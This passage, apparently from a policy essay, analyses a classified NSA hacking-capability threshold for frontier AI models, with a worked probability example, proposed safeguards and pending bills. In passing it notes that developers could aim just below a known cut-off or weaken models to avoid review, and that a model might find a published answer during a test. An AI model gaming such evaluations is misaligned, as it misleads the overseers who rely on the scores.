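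De Mooy wants a public computing limit to decide which models get the classified tests. After Kaplan's statement, a limit of 10^26 operations looks too high, since a capable model might fall below it and never be tested. A limit of 10^25 would catch more capable models but also more small companies. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, made that objection to a draft federal bill with a 10^25 cut-off, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He said leading models use about 10^27 operations, a hundred times as many. Kaplan's statement suggests that the gap is much smaller for many good models. The two sides can argue about the number because the draft's cut-off is public.

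Another candidate for a public measure is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the main part of its training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that laboratories adopt "common limits" based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code, among other things. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in hacking ability, which makes loss a weak substitute for the NSA's test.

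A cut-off can also be stated in words. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that on 10 November the company told investors it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that it did not think its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the company's overall progress.

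A published threshold can still leave a lot to judgement. But outsiders could compare the two statements and ask Anthropic what it would do differently. If the NSA decided that a model fell below its classified threshold and reversed that decision the next day, outsiders couldn't question the change.

Officials could make a numerical cut-off more useful by publishing the scores of a few older models with it. If developers knew that the cut-off was 70 and a model already on sale had scored 60, they could run both that model and their own new one through their own hacking tests and compare the results. An adversary can buy access to the older model anyway, so it would learn little from the score. The main drawback is that a dishonest developer could aim below the cut-off more accurately.

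### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers to show how a hidden cut-off can affect a developer's plans. Suppose a developer expects its model to score 62 on the NSA's benchmark, and the model counts as covered if it scores 70 or more. The errors in the developer's estimate follow a bell curve with a standard error of 5, so the real score has about a two in three chance of falling between 57 and 67.

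If the developer knows the cut-off, the model has to beat expectations by 8 points, or 1.6 standard errors. Writing Φ(z) for the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard errors, the chance of coverage is

1 − Φ(8 / 5) = 1 − Φ(1.6) ≈ 0.05.

A covered model is subject to a review of up to 30 days. If every review takes the full 30 days, the expected delay is about 1.6 days.

Now suppose the cut-off is secret. The developer's best guess is still 70, but its belief has a standard deviation of 10, so it thinks the cut-off could easily be 60 or 80. The uncertainty about the score and the uncertainty about the cut-off combine to √(5² + 10²), or about 11.2 points. The chance of coverage becomes

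1 − Φ(8 / 11.2) ≈ 0.24,

and the expected delay rises to about 7.1 days.

If the cut-off really is 70, the model is no more likely to face a review than before, and only the developer's belief has changed. But a company can't plan for an average delay of 7.1 days, because the review either happens or doesn't. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), advised developers to consider whether their release timelines should allow for the full 30 days. If the chance of review were 5 per cent, many would risk announcing a launch date, but at 24 per cent a careful company might keep a whole month free, which three times out of four it would not need.

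A developer could also limit its model's abilities to avoid a review. To be 95 per cent sure of avoiding one, it would need an expected score of about 62 if it knew the cut-off, and about 52 if it didn't. The ten-point difference would include abilities that defenders could have used. The National Research Council found that encryption companies were similarly cautious in the 1990s.

A hidden cut-off, however, gives a developer less reason to prepare for review if its model is probably over the line. If the expected score were 78, the developer would put its chance of review at 95 per cent with a known cut-off but only 76 per cent with a hidden one.

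A quick advance determination removes most of this problem for that model. Suppose the NSA answers within five days, while the developer is still finishing other safety tests. The developer then knows whether the model is covered, instead of facing a 24 per cent chance that it is, and can announce a date or start the review. If it still has a month of other work, the review might not delay the launch. Officials may not allow this, since they told companies in August that they preferred models nearly ready for release.

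The answer has to come quickly. If the developer has to stop work while it waits, the five-day wait alone is more than three times the 1.6 days it would have expected to lose with a public cut-off. The published order sets no deadline for an answer. In this example, a promise to answer within a few days would help the developer about as much as a public cut-off, and would reveal nothing about hacking.

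A developer can also use an answer about one model to estimate whether the next will be covered. Suppose it plans a version that will score exactly four points higher than the current one. Without an answer, it would put the new version's chance of coverage at about 36 per cent. After hearing that the current model isn't covered, it would lower this to about 16 per cent, because the answer is evidence that the cut-off is fairly high or the current model's score fairly low. A company that asks about several models a year will gradually work out the cut-off, but a small developer that asks once will not. The companies that critics already consider favoured will therefore learn it fastest.

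### Test items, deadlines and reasons

The NSA has good reason to keep its tasks secret while it is using them, since a private test set stops models from memorising the answers. The secrecy probably needn't last long, because benchmarks age quickly. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, reported in early 2026 that the best models were becoming too capable for a well-known set of tasks from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Once the NSA has retired a task, publishing it would let outsiders look for faults in the marking.

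A task that uses a real software flaw has to stay secret until people have fixed the flaw. The order, as published in the Federal Register, sets up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse to find and confirm vulnerabilities and coordinate the distribution of patches. Officials could release a task a fixed time after the clearinghouse had distributed the patch. A few tasks might reveal a method that still worked on other systems, as the design criteria for the Data Encryption Standard would have done, and those would need to stay secret for longer.

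Publishing the procedure is much easier to justify. The order already specifies who decides and how long the government may keep a covered model before the trusted partners get it. It does not specify how long a determination takes, how long the trusted-partner stage lasts, or whether a developer must seek a new determination after improving a model. None of this is about hacking techniques. A thief might want to know when a valuable model will be on a government computer, so officials could reasonably withhold where they keep it and how they guard it, while still publishing the deadlines.

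The reasons in each case would be harder to publish. An unclassified summary can help the developer, but the public can't tell from it whether it is fair. An outside reviewer could help with that. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic let METR see unpublished evidence behind one of its risk reports. METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. In its published review, METR tried to mark each conclusion that depended on non-public evidence and reported that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions.

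The NSA could let a reviewer with a security clearance do the same for a sample of its findings. The reviewer would publish whether the evidence supported each finding, without describing the tasks. Readers would have to trust the reviewer, but the reviewer would not be the agency that made the decision. However, Anthropic chose to invite METR, and the order gives nobody a right to such access.

### Overall results and the halt to public evaluations

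Until this summer the US government published results for individual models. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, released an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and one of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. In June officials told CAISI to stop while agencies put the order into effect. Budd cited both evaluations in his letter asking the White House to let CAISI continue.

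The centre could apparently keep testing models internally, according to a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June relayed by Gizmodo. Some officials thought the order had given another group work that CAISI was already doing. The instruction was one of several setbacks for the centre. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that in April the White House removed the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of a web page about the centre's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft.

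The pause has outlasted its stated reason, since officials finished the framework by August. Congress began asking that month why the reports had stopped. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported that the centre was still not publishing. By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

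A detailed report on a model's hacking ability could help someone choose which model to misuse, so the government's concern about misuse has some basis. But the British institute publishes evaluations of American models too, so adversaries can already read some such reports. Americans who relied on CAISI for warnings about flaws in Chinese models have lost more than adversaries have. ABC News compares AI testing with car safety, where the government crash-tests cars and publishes the results so that buyers can compare vehicles.

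Annual totals would be less sensitive than reports on single models. The government could publish how many models developers submitted, how many it found to be covered, how long the reviews took and how often officials changed a finding. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already publishes how many plants fail its mock attacks. But there are far fewer AI developers than reactors. If a quarterly report counted three submissions and two covered models, anyone following the news could probably identify the models. A yearly report published after a delay of some months would mostly avoid this, and it would still show whether a typical review took ten days or the full thirty.

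Like the encryption approval rates, the totals would leave out any product that a company had weakened or postponed after private talks.

### What each safeguard would cost

Some parts of the threshold will probably stay secret. Several safeguards could make that secrecy less harmful, and most have been tried in other fields.

| Safeguard | What it would add | Main cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
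| Lawyers with clearances for developers | Someone on the developer's side could read the classified evidence | Background checks, secure rooms and some risk of leaks | The lawyer could not tell the engineers what was in it |
| An independent advocate | Someone would argue against the officials when they set or changed the threshold | A small permanent staff with technical skills | The order provides no judge to hear the argument |
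| Inspector general audits | Auditors could compare how officials treated different companies | Expert staff and access to every test record | Findings may arrive after developers have replaced the models |
| Reports to Congress | Lawmakers would know the rule before they wrote new laws | Little money, but more people with access | Members could not discuss the details in public |
| Expiry dates | Officials would have to reconsider an old cut-off | Repeated work for the testers | Officials could renew it without much thought |
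| Delayed declassification | Outsiders could check past decisions | Staff to review each document | It would come too late for the developer concerned |

Giving security clearances only to a developer's lawyers would not help the developer much. A lawyer might notice that officials had skipped a step or used the wrong cut-off, but most scoring mistakes are technical. An engineer who had worked on the model would be much more likely to notice, for example, that it had found a published answer during the test. The government could also clear one or two engineers at each company. A large laboratory could easily spare them, but a start-up with ten employees might not want two of them waiting for background checks.

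Independent advocates are effective in the FISA court because a judge hears both sides and has to decide. The NSA director could appoint someone to argue that a proposed cut-off was too low or too high, but could then ignore the argument. Congress could give the advocate more influence by requiring the director to respond in writing, so that auditors could read the response later.

Unlike any developer, an inspector general could see every company's scores. If officials had let one company's model through at 71 and stopped another's at 70, an audit would find the inconsistency. With perhaps a dozen models a year, the auditors could check them all.

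Reports to Congress are easy to produce, but the phone-records programme shows that they can achieve little when members have to read them in a secure room without their staff. A report would be more useful if the relevant committees' own technical staff could read it and if it came with a public version.

An expiry date suits a test that goes out of date in months, but renewals can become routine, as they did with the phone-records programme. The rule should require new reasons, or at least new test results, for each renewal. Officials could declassify and publish a cut-off when it expired. They might miss the date, as they did with this year's FISA opinion, so Congress could make an expired cut-off public automatically unless the NSA director explained in writing why it should stay secret.

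All of these measures need staff. The Brennan Center notes that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the three agencies that set up the classified tests, has lost a third of its workforce and nearly all its senior career officials. If the same few experts have to run the tests, brief the auditors and prepare old tasks for release, developers may wait longer for answers. It would make sense to start with the measures that need the fewest experts, probably the published deadlines, expiry dates and yearly totals.

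### Bills pending in late 2026

The bills now under discussion mostly rely on public rules and would not change the NSA's threshold. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reproduces an October post in which Sacks said that Anthropic wrote the draft federal bill he criticised. He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to frontier companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for federal legislation on AI safety. A federal statute could require parts of the framework to be published, whereas a state can't order the NSA to disclose anything.

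The states can still build a public system alongside the secret one. New York and Illinois have adopted laws similar to California's SB 53, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) explains that SB 53 is meant to have companies design their own precautions and publish the evidence for them, with government bodies then checking their claims. This gives the public far more to read than the federal framework does. It also depends on companies being honest about tests they run themselves, which is why Ziosi and colleagues think California needs to strengthen its capacity for outside evaluation.

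California's legislators introduced several further bills on 7 December. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, expects AB 1, from Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, to pass in something like its present form and sees it as strengthening SB 53. SB 27, from Josh Becker, the senator who gave a statement in the Protect Democracy case, is much more aggressive. It would limit how much computing power companies may devote to AI research and could eventually limit how fast capabilities advance. Here too, government officials would change the limits over time, but developers could presumably read them.

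PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reported the next day on a proposal to place independent auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models. These auditors could see how a company's models, including unreleased ones, did on its own hacking tests. But they could not tell whether a model had crossed the federal threshold unless the NSA gave them clearances and told them what the threshold was.
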